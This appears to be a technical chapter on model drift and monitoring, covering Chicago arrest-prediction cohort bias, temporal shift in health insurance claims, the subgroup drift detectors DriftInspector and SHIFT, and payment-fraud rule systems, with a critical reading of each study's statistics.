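A detector that relies on outcomes is too slow for a break like this. Hospitals often identify sepsis cases from diagnosis codes assigned at discharge, so the curve would still have been based on patients admitted weeks earlier. The number of alerts per 100 patients is available the same day. Exceeding a limit on that number doesn't show whether the extra alerts are false, but it can prompt staff to review a sample of flagged patients at once. Recalibration would have been difficult in the first weeks because there were few completed cases.

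Cabanillas Silva and colleagues, most of whom work for the health software company Dedalus, tested models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals. They found no surge in alerts during the pandemic and no significant change in AUC. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury, and the shifts didn't measurably reduce the models' usefulness for decisions. The sepsis and delirium outcomes came from diagnosis codes, while the kidney outcome came from standard clinical criteria, so some of the apparent drift may reflect changes in how the hospitals coded diagnoses.

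## Arrests in Chicago: risk factors that meant less for a later generation

In the veterans' hospitals, most of the drift came from a changing mix of patients or a rarer outcome. A study of arrests in Chicago gives clearer evidence of a change in how features relate to the outcome. Montana, Nagin and colleagues trained models on people born between 1979 and 1988 and applied them to people born in the mid-1990s (*Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, 2023). The models predicted far too many arrests in the younger group, and their rankings of the riskiest people differed from those of newer models.

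The researchers call this error *cohort bias*. A birth cohort is a group of people born at about the same time. Cohort bias is a systematic gap between a younger cohort's actual arrests and those predicted by a model trained on an older cohort.

### Two generations from the same city

The data come from the Project on Human Development in Chicago Neighborhoods, which enrolled a representative sample of the city's children in the mid-1990s. Montana and colleagues studied 1,057 of these children, who were newborns or aged 9, 12 or 15 at the start. The newborns are the younger group, and the rest are the older group. The outcome is at least one arrest between ages 17 and 24, according to Illinois records that run to 2020.

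The researchers used two sets of features. The "classic" set has six: sex, race or ethnicity, self-control in adolescence, whether the family received welfare, the caregiver's marital status, and how recently the caregiver's family had immigrated. The full set has 35 and adds features such as aggression, household income, parents' education, and the neighbourhood's rates of poverty and violent crime. The main results come from ordinary logistic regression on the classic set and lasso regression on the full set. Lasso limits overfitting by shrinking the features' weights, some of them to zero. Ridge regression and random forests gave similar results.

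To measure calibration, they fitted a straight line through zero to the predicted risks $p_i$ and the actual outcomes $y_i$ (1 for an arrest, 0 for none). The slope of that line is

$$b=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,y_i}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

A slope of 1 means that the predictions were right on average, and a slope of 0.5 means that arrests were half as common as predicted. The slope resembles the mortality ratio in the Dutch study, but it gives more weight to people with high predictions. An arrest counts three times as much at a predicted risk of 60% as at 20%. This makes the slope more relevant to a risk flag than a plain ratio of totals.

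### Predictions that were far too high

| | Logistic regression, classic features | Lasso, all 35 features |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, older group | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Slope, younger group | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Overprediction, younger group | 89% | 56% |
| AUC, older group | 0.726 | 0.730 |
| AUC, younger group | 0.669 | 0.712 |

The overprediction is $1/b-1$. If the classic model predicts an average risk of 60% for a group of younger people, their actual arrest rate would be about 32%, based on the fitted line. For the lasso model, it would be about 38%.

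Optimism could explain some of the fall in the slopes, but not much. Logistic regression nearly always gives a slope close to 1 on its own training data, and it's unclear from the paper's main text whether the older group's results came from held-out people. About 700 of the 1,057 participants were in the older group, judging by figures in an earlier study of the same people, *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (Neil, Sampson and Nagin, 2021). A model with six features overfits a sample of that size only slightly, so its slope would probably be a few hundredths lower on new people from the same generation.

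The younger group had only about 350 people, so the size of the overprediction is uncertain. By a rough calculation, it could be anywhere from 50% to 140%, and the slope of 0.53 has a standard error of about 0.06. The overprediction is much too large to be chance, but chance could explain both falls in AUC, because the AUC in the younger group has a standard error of about 0.04.

### Half of the highest-risk group changed

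Montana and colleagues ranked the younger people by risk twice, first with a model trained on the older group and then with one trained on the younger group itself. They used cross-validation for the second ranking, so nobody's own outcome affected their rank. They then compared who was in the highest-risk quarter of each ranking, which is the most important comparison for a risk flag.

On average, the quarter of young people flagged by the old model and the quarter flagged by an up-to-date model had only 53% of their members in common. The overlap ranged from 44% to 64% across the eight combinations of method and feature set, compared with 25% for two quarters picked at random. If a city used the old model to flag 250 of 1,000 young people, an up-to-date model would replace nearly 120 of them.

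The old model may lose less precision than its 53% overlap with the new model suggests. Suppose the arrest rate is 35% among people both models flag, 28% among those only the new model flags, and 18% among those only the old one flags. Precision is then about 32% for the new model and 27% for the old one, a gap of five points, even though nearly half of the people the old model flags are not flagged by the new one.

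The researchers attribute the mismatch to cohort bias because models trained on the older group produced rankings much more similar to one another. Whatever the method and features, the quarters of the older group that these models ranked as highest-risk overlapped by 65% to 98%. But all of those models were trained on the same people. A model trained on a different 350 people, perhaps 60 of whom had an arrest, would produce a somewhat different ranking even if nothing had changed between the generations. Judging roughly from the paper's standard errors, this noise alone would limit the overlap to about three-quarters with the classic features, and to less with all 35.

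The lowest and highest overlaps also suggest that noise had a large effect. The overlap was 44% for ordinary logistic regression on all 35 features and 64% for lasso on the same features. The social change was the same in both cases, so the 20-point difference must come from the methods, and ordinary logistic regression overfits more. A better comparison would train two models on separate halves of the older group and measure how much their top quarters overlap. Without that figure, the 53% is good evidence that old and new flags pick out different people, but it overstates how much of the difference is due to time.

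### Why lowering every prediction is not enough

The simplest repair is to lower all the predictions to match the new arrest rate. In a logistic regression, this means lowering the intercept, the constant to which the model adds each person's weighted features. When the researchers fitted the classic model separately to each generation, the intercept fell from −0.77 to −1.70. If the features are standardised, as the standard errors suggest, an average person's arrest risk fell from about 32% to about 16%.

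Lowering the intercept by that amount would cut a predicted risk of 60% to 37% and one of 40% to 21%. The average prediction would be about right again, but a rule that flags the top quarter would still flag the same people, as with the veterans' risk score.

The weights of the features changed as well. A positive weight raises the predicted risk and a negative one lowers it:

| Feature | Weight, born 1979–1988 | Weight, born mid-1990s | p-value of the difference |
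|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Low self-control | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Family on welfare | 0.21 | −0.11 | 0.07 |
| Single caregiver | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.007 |
| Divorced, separated or widowed caregiver | −0.10 | 0.45 | 0.002 |
| First-generation immigrant caregiver | −0.50 | 0.45 | 0.001 |

However, sex and self-control remained about as informative as before, having a single caregiver became a stronger sign of risk, and having an immigrant caregiver switched from a sign of lower risk to a sign of higher risk. The old model would therefore rank children of immigrants too low within the younger generation, and changing the intercept would not correct this. Even when such changes offset one another on average, as they did in the Polish intensive care data, they can still cause a model to rank the wrong people highest.

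The model has ten such weights, and chance would rarely produce three differences with p-values below 0.01. The individual rows are less reliable because, as Montana and colleagues warn, which weights change depends on the other features in the model. The table is therefore better evidence of general instability in the weights than of anything specific about immigrant families.

Robert Sampson, one of the study's researchers, reports in *Marked by Time*, his 2026 account of the Chicago research, that people born in the 1980s with high self-control had the same arrest rate at age 20 as people born in the 1990s with low self-control. He concludes that the meaning of self-control had changed. The stable weight for self-control suggests a simpler explanation, that self-control still separated people about as well as before but arrests had become much rarer at every level of it.

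### The same error within racial and high-risk groups

Racial bias could cause some of the overprediction, so the researchers checked calibration separately for Black people, Latinos, and a combined group of White and other people. The classic model was well calibrated for all three groups in the older generation. In the younger generation, its slopes ranged from 0.45 to 0.60, and the lasso model's slopes ranged from 0.56 to 0.70. Every group had far fewer arrests than predicted, so cohort bias is a separate problem from racial bias. With only about 80 to 140 younger people in each group, the differences between the slopes could easily be due to chance.

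Another possibility is that arrests had fallen only among people at low risk, in which case a flag for the riskiest might still be accurate. Montana and colleagues tested this in three ways:

- They added an arrest at age 17 or 18 as a feature and predicted arrests from 19 to 24. The slopes rose to 0.60 for the classic model and 0.74 for lasso, which still means overpredictions of about 67% and 35%.
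- They looked only at people whose scores for low self-control were more than two standard deviations above average, and again found too few arrests for the predictions.
- They looked only at people in the top quarter of predicted risk, with similar results.

The test on the top quarter is the closest to a real flag. The self-control test is much weaker. If the scores follow a normal distribution, only about 2% of people, or about eight members of the younger group, would be that far above average.

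How much precision a flag loses also depends on the outcome it predicts. Neil and colleagues grouped the same participants by how often they were arrested at each age. A middle group, with occasional arrests that peaked around age 19, shrank from 21% of the older generation to 9% of the younger one. The group with frequent arrests shrank only from 4.9% to 3.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The falling base rate would therefore have reduced precision less for a flag predicting frequent arrests than for one predicting any arrest. The flag for frequent arrests might still have overestimated the number of arrests per person, because arrest rates within the frequent-arrest group also differed between the generations.

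### Less crime, or fewer arrests for the same conduct

An arrest depends on what a person does and on what the police do about it. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines risk scores for people facing felony charges and treats rearrest as a proxy for reoffending. Its researchers simulated the true offences because nobody observes them directly.

Policing in Chicago changed a great deal over the period. In an essay for Vital City, Sampson writes that drug arrests fell by 90% between 1995 and 2020 and disorder arrests by nearly 100%. Montana and colleagues repeated their analysis without drug arrests and got almost identical results, so drug policing can't be the whole explanation. But they kept disorder arrests in, and those also depend heavily on police policy.

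An earlier analysis of the same data, which the study cites, found that changes in behaviour and in enforcement contributed about equally to the difference in arrests. This implies that the model overestimated offending by less than it overestimated arrests. Suppose offending fell by 27% and the chance of arrest for an offender also fell by 27%. Arrests would fall to 53% of their old level, matching the classic model's slope. The model would then overestimate arrests by 89% but offending by only about 37%. The lower figure is the relevant one for a judge who wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime.

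The study is also limited to one city during an unusually large fall in arrests. Its participants are a sample of the general population, whereas courts mostly use risk tools on people who already have an arrest. Those tools also usually rely on criminal records and look less than seven years ahead. When the researchers used arrests at ages 17 to 21 to predict arrests at 22 to 24, the overprediction remained. They recommend repeating the study on people already in the justice system.

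### The comparison with judges

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan published a comment on the Chicago study in the same journal in 2023 (Ludwig, *Curriculum Vitae*, 2025). The three have worked together for years on algorithms and human decisions, but in their wider work they focus on how much good an algorithm can do. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on algorithms in criminal justice, medicine, education and regulation. They found that each one produced large benefits and paid for itself. They concluded that governments should fund much more development and careful evaluation of such tools, though not necessarily expand these particular ones.

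The Chicago researchers don't reject prediction either. They point out that the alternative is a human decision, and that judges may have cohort bias too. A judge whose sense of risk dates from the early 1990s might overestimate the danger from a defendant in 2015 by more than an old algorithm would. The Chicago data can't show whether this happens, because they contain no human predictions to compare with the models' predictions.

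Montana and colleagues argue that overprediction matters even if a court uses the tool only to rank defendants, because the harm from a mistake depends on the actual risk. A tool can correctly identify the riskiest tenth of defendants even when few people in that tenth are dangerous, and a court that always detains that tenth will detain more people unnecessarily as crime falls. A court could avoid this by checking the current outcome rate in each risk tier and changing its policy to match, but that wouldn't help if the ranking itself had become outdated.

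Estimates of benefits can also become outdated. Montana and colleagues give the example of the Perry preschool programme, whose participants were born around 1960, just before a long rise in American crime. Researchers estimated that its benefits, including less crime, were worth about seven times its cost. The same programme would have less crime to prevent among children born into a safer period, and estimates of an algorithm's returns call for the same caution.

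### New York's pretrial tool and the limits of updating

Risk tools in use can go without an update for about as long as the gap between the Chicago generations. Montana and colleagues report that intervals of ten years, or even more than 15, between updates are common. New York City's Criminal Justice Agency used a tool from 2003 until 2020 without updating it, a case Sampson also discusses in his Vital City essay. The tool predicted whether defendants would miss a court date, not whether they would be arrested again, so the Chicago results don't show how inaccurate it had become. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) acknowledge the agency's support for building a new algorithm at the University of Chicago Crime Lab, which Ludwig directs. In an April 2026 conversation with Vital City, *Does When We're Born Make Us Who We Are?*, Sampson said that New York was now at the forefront of updating its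 tools.

The problem extends beyond New York. *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment* (Fazel, Sariaslan and Fanshawe, 2022) lists risk factors based on dated evidence as one weakness of criminal justice tools generally.

As with the 24-month loans, frequent updates help but don't remove label delay. A tool that scores 17-year-olds on their risk of arrest up to age 24 has full outcomes only for people who have turned 25. Even if its owners retrain it every year, the newest people in its training data are eight years older than the people it scores. The two Chicago groups were born six to 17 years apart, so even a perfectly maintained tool could have a gap within that range. Predicting arrests over two years instead of eight would reduce the gap to about two years, but the tool wouldn't cover later arrests.

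Montana and colleagues suggest giving recent cases more weight in training. If a case's weight halves every three years, a case from ten years ago counts about a tenth as much as a new one. This makes the model more current but reduces the effective amount of data, which increases overfitting. They also suggest adding measures of wider social conditions as features. In their one similar attempt, adding neighbourhood census figures from when the participants were 9, 13 and 17 did not reduce the bias.

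Montana and colleagues note that many of the declines in arrests have since levelled off or reversed, so a model trained on the safest years could predict too few arrests. A lender, court or hospital therefore cannot simply lower its predictions in advance on the assumption that a past trend will continue.

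## Health insurance claims: finding the groups where an old model fails

The Chicago researchers compared an old model with an up-to-date one for a single outcome. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) made a similar comparison for 242 medical outcomes: 100 new diagnoses, 100 abnormal laboratory results and 42 kinds of procedure. It used the claims of more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. At the start of each month, the models predicted whether a patient would have the outcome in the next three months, mostly from what doctors and laboratories had recorded in the past 30 days.

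There were 1,010 tasks between 2015 and 2020, one for each outcome in each year with enough history to test. The previous year's model was out of date for the population as a whole in 9.7% of tasks, and for at least one group of patients in 93.0%. The 9.7% figure is well supported, but the 93.0% figure probably depends heavily on how the algorithm chooses its groups.

### Comparing the old model with a new one

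Let $f_{t-1}$ be a model trained on last year's data, $f_t$ a model trained on this year's data, and $\phi_{D_t}$ a score measured on this year's data. Ji and colleagues define a task as having shifted if

$$\phi_{D_t}(f_t)-\phi_{D_t}(f_{t-1})>0.$$

They used logistic regression for both models and AUC for the score. To test a group, they calculate both scores on its members only.

A more common method is to check whether the old model scores lower than it used to, but this can give a different answer from comparing it with a model trained on current data. Suppose a model had an AUC of 0.80 last year and has 0.74 this year. If a model trained on this year's data also reaches only 0.74, the outcome has become harder to predict and retraining would not help. Now suppose the old model still scores 0.80 but a new one would score 0.85. The old model is then out of date, even though its score has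 not dropped.

In the claims data, the 2017 model for slow blood clotting did worse in 2018 than in 2017, but the 2018 model did no better. The 2019 model for colonoscopies had a higher AUC in 2020 than in 2019, but the 2020 model clearly did better. Across all tasks, the common method found 72 shifts and the new definition found 98, but only 37 were found by both.

The definition measures how much a new model would improve on the old one, which can differ from how much the old one has worsened over time. A rule whose precision fell from 70% to 50% would not count as shifted if no new model could do better. AUC also stays the same when only the base rate changes, so the scan can miss a loss of precision like that of the veterans' risk score. The 9.7% may therefore be lower than the share of tasks in which a risk flag would have lost precision.

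### How the scan works

1. Divide the patients into training, validation and test sets. Each patient contributes 34 monthly records on average, and all of them go into the same set, so that no test patient has helped to train a model.
2. Fit last year's model and this year's model separately.
3. Label each of this year's training and validation records according to which model did better on it. A record gets a 1 if the new model's prediction was closer to what happened.
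4. Fit a decision tree that predicts these labels. The records that it predicts to be 1s form the group.
5. Drop tasks with too few patients or poorly fitting models. On the validation patients, the new model must also be significantly better inside the group, and must not be significantly better outside it.
6. Apply the unchanged tree to the test patients and measure the AUC gap within the group. To get a p-value, swap the two models' predictions for a random selection of patients, recalculate the gap, and repeat this 2,000 times.
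7. Collect the p-values from all tasks, limit the false discovery rate to 5%, and keep only the shifts with an AUC gap above 0.01.

The test for the whole population skips steps 3 and 4. Its results depend heavily on the year:

| Year | Tasks | Shifted in the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 142 | 10 (7%) |
| 2017 | 142 | 6 (4%) |
| 2018 | 242 | 12 (5%) |
| 2019 | 242 | 8 (3%) |
| 2020 | 242 | 62 (26%) |

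The pandemic year accounts for nearly two-thirds of the shifts. The earlier years combined had 36 shifts, a rate of under 5%. Of those 36, 32 involved laboratory results, including ten that involved versions of a single kidney test.

### A renamed test and a change in billing

The kidney test estimates how fast the kidneys filter blood. Between 2017 and 2018, most laboratories in the data switched to a different formula for it, and the results were recorded under a new name. If a 2017 model correctly predicted that a patient would have a low result in 2018, the prediction could still count as wrong because the result appeared under the new name. When Ji and colleagues merged the six versions of the test into one outcome, the 2017 model did as well on 2018 data as the 2018 model, both with an AUC of about 0.91.

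The other case is inpatient consultations, in which a hospital doctor asks a specialist for an opinion. In 2018, 7.5% of patients with a recent record of heart failure had a consultation within three months, compared with 0.52% of all patients. In 2019 the figures were 1.8% and 0.35%. A flag based on heart failure would have lost about three-quarters of its precision. The lower base rate explains only part of this fall, because by the odds formula it alone would have reduced precision to about 5.2%.

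Ji and colleagues traced the change to billing. They report that Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, stopped paying for these consultations in March 2018. The rate fell from 1.3% to 0.4% among Medicare patients in the data and stayed at 0.4% among everyone else. The models had no feature for Medicare, but heart failure was a good substitute because it appeared in 1.8% of Medicare patients' records and fewer than 0.1% of other patients'. The rule was partly picking out people by their insurer, so it lost precision when that insurer changed its policy.

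On 2019 data, the AUC was 0.760 for the new model and 0.741 for the old one. The gap of 0.019 looks small given that the same change removed most of the heart-failure flag's precision.

Two attempts to repair the old model made it worse. Scaling down its predictions for patients with heart failure or narrowed heart arteries gave an AUC of 0.712. Keeping only the features whose effects were significant and had the same sign in both years gave 0.705. The first repair was right to lower the predictions for patients with heart failure but probably lowered them too much, because these patients were still about five times as likely as average to have a consultation.

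For predicting headaches in 2020, by contrast, better features mattered more than newer data. With features that covered the past 30 days, the 2019 model had an AUC of 0.616 on 2020 data and the 2020 model had 0.634. With features that covered the past year, the AUCs were 0.678 and 0.692. The task still counts as shifted because the 2020 model scored higher with both sets of features, but the 2019 model with a year of history scored well above the 2020 model with 30 days.

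### Did 93% of tasks really have a failing group?

The algorithm looks for groups where the old model does worse, so it might find patients for whom the old model did worse only by chance. The held-out test deals with this, as it does for a lucky leaf, and the limit on false discoveries should keep chance results to about 5% of the findings.

The test doesn't address a second problem, which is that the tree can use the outcome itself to define the group. Ji and colleagues allow this on purpose. They note that if doctors start screening for a cancer at 45 instead of 50, the old model will fail on patients aged 45 to 50 who have the cancer, and that this is a natural group to describe. But using the outcome this way can also produce a failing group when nothing has changed.

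Suppose half of 500 men and half of 500 women have some outcome. Model A predicts a 40% chance for every man and 60% for every woman, and model B does the reverse. Both models are useless, with an AUC of 0.5. If we select only the people for whom B's prediction was closer to the actual outcome, we get the 250 men who had the outcome, to whom B gave 60%, and the 250 women who did not, to whom B gave 40%. Within this group, B ranks everyone correctly and has an AUC of 1, while A has an AUC of 0.

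Testing on new patients would give the same result, with a tiny p-value, because B is right about men with the outcome and women without it in any sample. The remaining 500 people form an equally good group in which B fails and A is perfect. So this kind of search can find a failing group for either of two models just because they disagree.

A small trial in the paper suggests that this happened in practice. Before the main scan, Ji and colleagues tried four methods of describing the groups on 15 tasks:

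| Method | AUC for predicting the labels | Failing groups found |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.99 | 0 |
| Single decision tree | 0.96 | 14 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.96 | 14 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0 |

The method that predicted the labels best found no failing groups. This is easier to explain if the groups depend on the outcome than if they reflect real changes in patients. A tree can split the patients by sex and then split each sex by outcome in opposite directions. A logistic regression can only add a fixed amount for having the outcome, so it can't describe a group such as "men with the outcome and women without it". A random forest usually considers a small random selection of features at each split, so with 15,000 other features it would seldom get to use the outcome. This explanation is an inference from the pattern of results, and the screening in step 5 may also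 have removed some of the groups. Ji and colleagues chose decision trees because the trees found the most failing groups.

They did run one check for noise, on a single task. They compared the 2015 and 2016 models' errors on each record, then did the same for two models both trained on 2016 data. The two 2016 models disagreed less, but they shared about two-thirds of their training patients, so they were bound to be similar. The labels also record only which model had the smaller error, however small the difference. A stronger check would train two models on separate patients from the same year and run the entire scan on them. If the scan found failing groups in most tasks, the 93% would be weak evidence of change over time.

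The low threshold is a third reason for caution. An AUC gap of 0.01 means the new model ranks one more pair of patients correctly in every hundred. The data contain roughly 8.6 million monthly records a year, so even a small gap will often be statistically significant, and a held-out test doesn't show whether it matters. The gaps were usually much larger in the groups than in the whole population, but selecting on the outcome would inflate them too. Raising the threshold would not solve the problem, because a small AUC gap can accompany a large fall in a flag's precision, as the consultation example shows. Measuring the flag's precision directly would be better.

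Monitoring means deciding which patients' predictions to distrust before their outcomes are known, so it requires groups defined only by features.

### DriftInspector: tracking thousands of groups at once

Many teams choose such groups by hand, which works only if someone thinks of the right ones. Practitioners in four of the seven sessions held for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) said they track results separately for segments such as countries or customer types.

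Tracking only overall accuracy can miss a model's failure in a small group. In *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) simulated a model whose accuracy fell to zero for 2% of cases, which lowered overall accuracy by only about two points. Four standard drift detectors were almost perfect when the changed group made up at least 10% of the data, but they missed many changes in smaller groups.

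The same researchers built a tool called DriftInspector (Giobergia, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*). During training, it lists every combination of feature values that covers at least a set share of cases, such as "women under 36 who work in the private sector". With a minimum share of 1%, it finds 192,099 overlapping groups in Adult, a standard census data set.

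DriftInspector finds the members of all these groups with one matrix multiplication. If a group has three conditions, each has a weight of one-third. A case that meets all three conditions gets a score of 1 and is a member, while a case that meets only two gets two-thirds, which the program rounds down to 0. This method makes the tool about 100 times faster than running the next fastest detector on every group separately.

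It then compares each group's accuracy in an early reference window with its accuracy in the current window:

$$t=\frac{|\mu_{\text{ref}}-\mu_{\text{now}}|}{\sqrt{v_{\text{ref}}+v_{\text{now}}}}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the estimated accuracy and $v$ is the variance of that estimate. The tool raises an alarm if $t$ exceeds 5 in any group. The formula works for any proportion, so a bank could track a flag's precision by counting correct flags as successes and false ones as failures.

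The threshold has to be as strict as 5 because there are 192,099 groups. If nothing had changed, a threshold of 3 would still produce about 500 alarms by chance, whereas a threshold of 5 would produce 0.1 on average. The stricter threshold also misses some real declines. If a group has 400 cases in each window and its accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, $t$ is only 4.0 and there is no alarm. The group would need about 630 cases in each window to trigger one.

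Giobergia, de Alfaro and colleagues tested DriftInspector on the census data and on celebrity photographs. In some runs, they picked a random group and gradually corrupted its data by reversing outcomes in the census data or blurring the photographs. DriftInspector missed 15% of these changes in the census data and 2% in the photographs. DDM, a detector that tracks the overall error rate, missed 25% in the census data and 12% in the photographs. DriftInspector raised false alarms in fewer than 2% of the runs without a change.

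Its alarms are less precise about which group has changed. In one run on the photographs, the corrupted group ranked 17th, and many of the groups above it were narrower versions of it. An analyst would need to read the top of the list as describing one problem rather than 17.

These experiments are a fairly easy test, since a reversed outcome or a blurred image is a much cleaner change than a new billing policy. The tool also needs true outcomes, so with the 24-month bank loans its alarms would come two years late. Failures in small groups are also hard to detect. A group that makes up 1% of the census data has about 41 cases in each window, and the model's accuracy on them would have to fall from 90% to about 43% to set off an alarm. Rarer groups are not on the list. Because DriftInspector compares a model with its own past, it can't distinguish an outdated model from an outcome that has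 become harder to predict.

### Searching for a failing group by features alone

DriftInspector checks a fixed list of groups. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, present a method called SHIFT that searches for a group, as the claims scan does, but defines it by features only. The user first sets a minimum group size and a tolerance $\tau$, the largest increase in error that is acceptable. Let $Z_0(x)$ and $Z_1(x)$ be the model's expected error for people with features $x$ in the old and new data. To look for a changed relation between features and outcome, SHIFT tests whether any sufficiently large group $A$ has

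$$E_1\left[Z_1(X)-Z_0(X)\mid X\in A\right]>\tau,$$

where $E_1$ is an average over the new data. A companion test looks for groups harmed by a change in the mix of cases. SHIFT uses one part of the data to find the most promising group and the rest to test it. Since membership depends only on features, a group like "men with the outcome and women without it" is impossible, and the held-out test does its job.

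In one case study, Singh and colleagues moved a model for predicting hospital readmission from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a group that contained 42% of the new patients. The method pointed to the number of earlier emergency visits as the main cause, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records in different ways. After the researchers corrected this difference, the test for a change in the mix of patients no longer found a significantly affected group.

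In the other case study, a model trained in Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance lost 13.7% of its accuracy in Louisiana, and 19.4% in a group of about half the people. Updating the model only for that group, and only for demographic features, gave an AUC of 0.748, compared with 0.730 for retraining it on everyone. The confidence intervals overlap considerably, so this is weak evidence that the targeted update is better. Both case studies compare places, not years, so they don't show how often groups like these appear as a model ages.

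SHIFT can also miss real changes. In one simulation with 8,000 cases from each setting, it detected a changed relation in a small group only 56% of the time. Finding no affected group is therefore poor evidence that the old model still works for every group, particularly at a hospital with fewer patients.

Other recent methods make different compromises. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends a similar search, with a minimum group size based on clinical considerations. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) groups similar cases into clusters and gives each cluster its own adaptive window, like the one in the veterans' hospital system. This worked better than a single window for all cases, but dividing the data arbitrarily brought less benefit. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou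 and colleagues, 2026) uses the branches of a decision tree to explain why a model's average prediction has changed. It doesn't require outcomes, so a lender could run it on this month's applications, but it can't show whether the new predictions are wrong.

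## Payment fraud: rules whose targets adapt

Payment companies still rely heavily on rules to catch fraudsters, who try to avoid detection. The patients in the health insurance data were not trying to avoid a model's predictions, although a new billing policy or a renamed test could still break the model.

### How accept, alert and decline rules combine

In a typical payment system, a machine-learning model gives each payment a fraud score. Rules then use the score and other facts about the payment to determine whether the system accepts it, declines it, or alerts a human analyst, who makes the final decision. Several rules with different actions often match the same payment, so each rule has a priority, and the system applies the matching rule with the highest priority.

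*ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020) describes an online merchant with 198 rules, where 30 accept payments, 89 alert an analyst and 79 decline payments. A payment that triggers no rule goes through. The top accept rules, with a priority of 15, override everything else, while the top decline rules, with a priority of 12, override every alert rule.

Payment fraud rules need a very low false-positive rate, which is the share of legitimate payments that they flag (1 − specificity). Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent and the rules catch half of them. If the rules also flag 1% of legitimate payments, they raise 990 false alarms and precision is 34%. If they flag 5%, they raise 4,950 false alarms and precision is 9%. Fifty rules that each flag a different 0.1% of legitimate payments will together flag 5%. *RIFF* (Martins, Bravo and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual limit for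 a whole system at under 2%, an average of under 0.04% for each of 50 such rules.

### A rule's precision depends on the other rules

Aparício and colleagues, who work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, use a hypothetical diagram to illustrate how a rule loses precision. In the diagram, an alert rule catches mostly fraud when an analyst adds it. Later the fraud moves elsewhere, and the rule ends up flagging only legitimate payments. They don't report the precision of any single real rule over time.

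The effect of fraudsters' adaptation would also be hard to measure, because a rule's precision depends on the merchant's other rules. Suppose an alert rule matches 100 payments, 40 of them fraudulent. An accept rule with a higher priority lets 50 of the 100 through because the customers have old accounts, and five of those 50 are fraudulent. The alert rule then acts on the other 50 payments, 35 of which are fraudulent, so its precision is 70%. If the merchant switches off the accept rule, the alert rule acts on all 100 payments and its precision falls to 40%, even though fraudsters haven't changed their behavior.

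Blacklists also make some rules depend on others. Some rules add a customer's email address or card to a blacklist, and others decline any payment from someone on it. If the merchant switches off the rules that fill the list, the rules that check it may have nothing to match.

Aparício and colleagues' test on simulated data shows how strong these interactions can be. Switching off 45 of 98 rules raised the share of frauds caught from 13% to 53%, while alerts rose only from 0.8% to 1.1% of payments. The likely reason is that the simulated accept rules were poor and many could override alert and decline rules. The accept rules were right 75% of the time on average, whereas accepting every payment would have been right 95% of the time.

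### Choosing which rules to keep

ARMS therefore evaluates whole combinations of rules. It replays past payments under each combination, works out which rule would have decided each payment, updates the blacklists, and compares the decisions with the known frauds. Nearly 200 rules allow far too many combinations to test them all, so ARMS uses shortcuts:

- A greedy search starts with every rule off and repeatedly switches on the one that helps most. It can miss two rules that work well only as a pair.
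- A genetic search starts with many random combinations and keeps the best few. It creates new ones by taking each rule's setting from one of two "parents", makes some random changes, and repeats the process.

Each merchant chooses the goal for ARMS. The merchant with 198 rules wanted fewer rules and fewer alerts while keeping at least 95% of the original *recall* (the usual term for sensitivity in fraud detection), and ARMS removed about half of its rules. A second merchant wanted to catch more fraud with fewer rules and no more false positives, and ARMS removed about 80% of its rules. Changing the rules' priorities brought no benefit at either merchant.

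These results don't show how fast rules decay, because many of the removed rules may have been redundant from the start. For a rough test of ageing over a few months, Aparício and colleagues' results on the last month of data can be compared for two rule combinations, one chosen from the oldest data and one from data three months newer. The two did almost equally well at the first merchant, but at the second the older combination was worse by the equivalent of about four points of recall. All these tests were run on past payments, not in live use.

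### Extracting rules from trees under a false-positive limit

ARMS prunes rules that people have written, whereas RIFF generates new ones from a decision tree. RIFF grows the tree on one part of the training data and turns each leaf into a candidate rule. It then picks the candidate with the highest precision on a separate part of the training data. It sets aside the payments that rule covers, picks the best rule for the remainder, and repeats until the false-positive rate reaches a limit, here 1%.

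Martins and colleagues raised the share of fraud in both parts of the data to 30%, so the intermediate precisions that RIFF calculates are not forecasts of precision in practice. A rule with 90% precision in such a sample has a likelihood ratio of 21, so its precision would be about 18% in a population where 1% of cases are fraudulent.

They tested RIFF on three data sets. The figures are the share of frauds or defaults caught at a false-positive rate of 1%:

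| | Bank account fraud (synthetic) | Payment fraud (real) | Credit card default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1 million | 3.5 million | 30,000 |
| Outcome rate | 1% | 7% | 22% |
| Test cases | later period | later period | random split |
| Hand-written rules | – | 16% | – |
| Single CART tree | 16% | 32% | 6% |
| RIFF rules from a CART tree | 18% | 36% | 14% |
| LightGBM (many trees combined) | 25% | 53% | 8% |

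On the real payments, RIFF caught more than twice as much fraud as rules that data scientists had tuned by hand. If the fraud rate in the test period was also 7%, precision was about 73% for RIFF and 54% for the hand-tuned rules. But Martins and colleagues don't say when the rules were last tuned, so the rules' age may explain part of the gap.

Two of the three tests used later cases, but neither had a same-period holdout, so the time loss is unknown.

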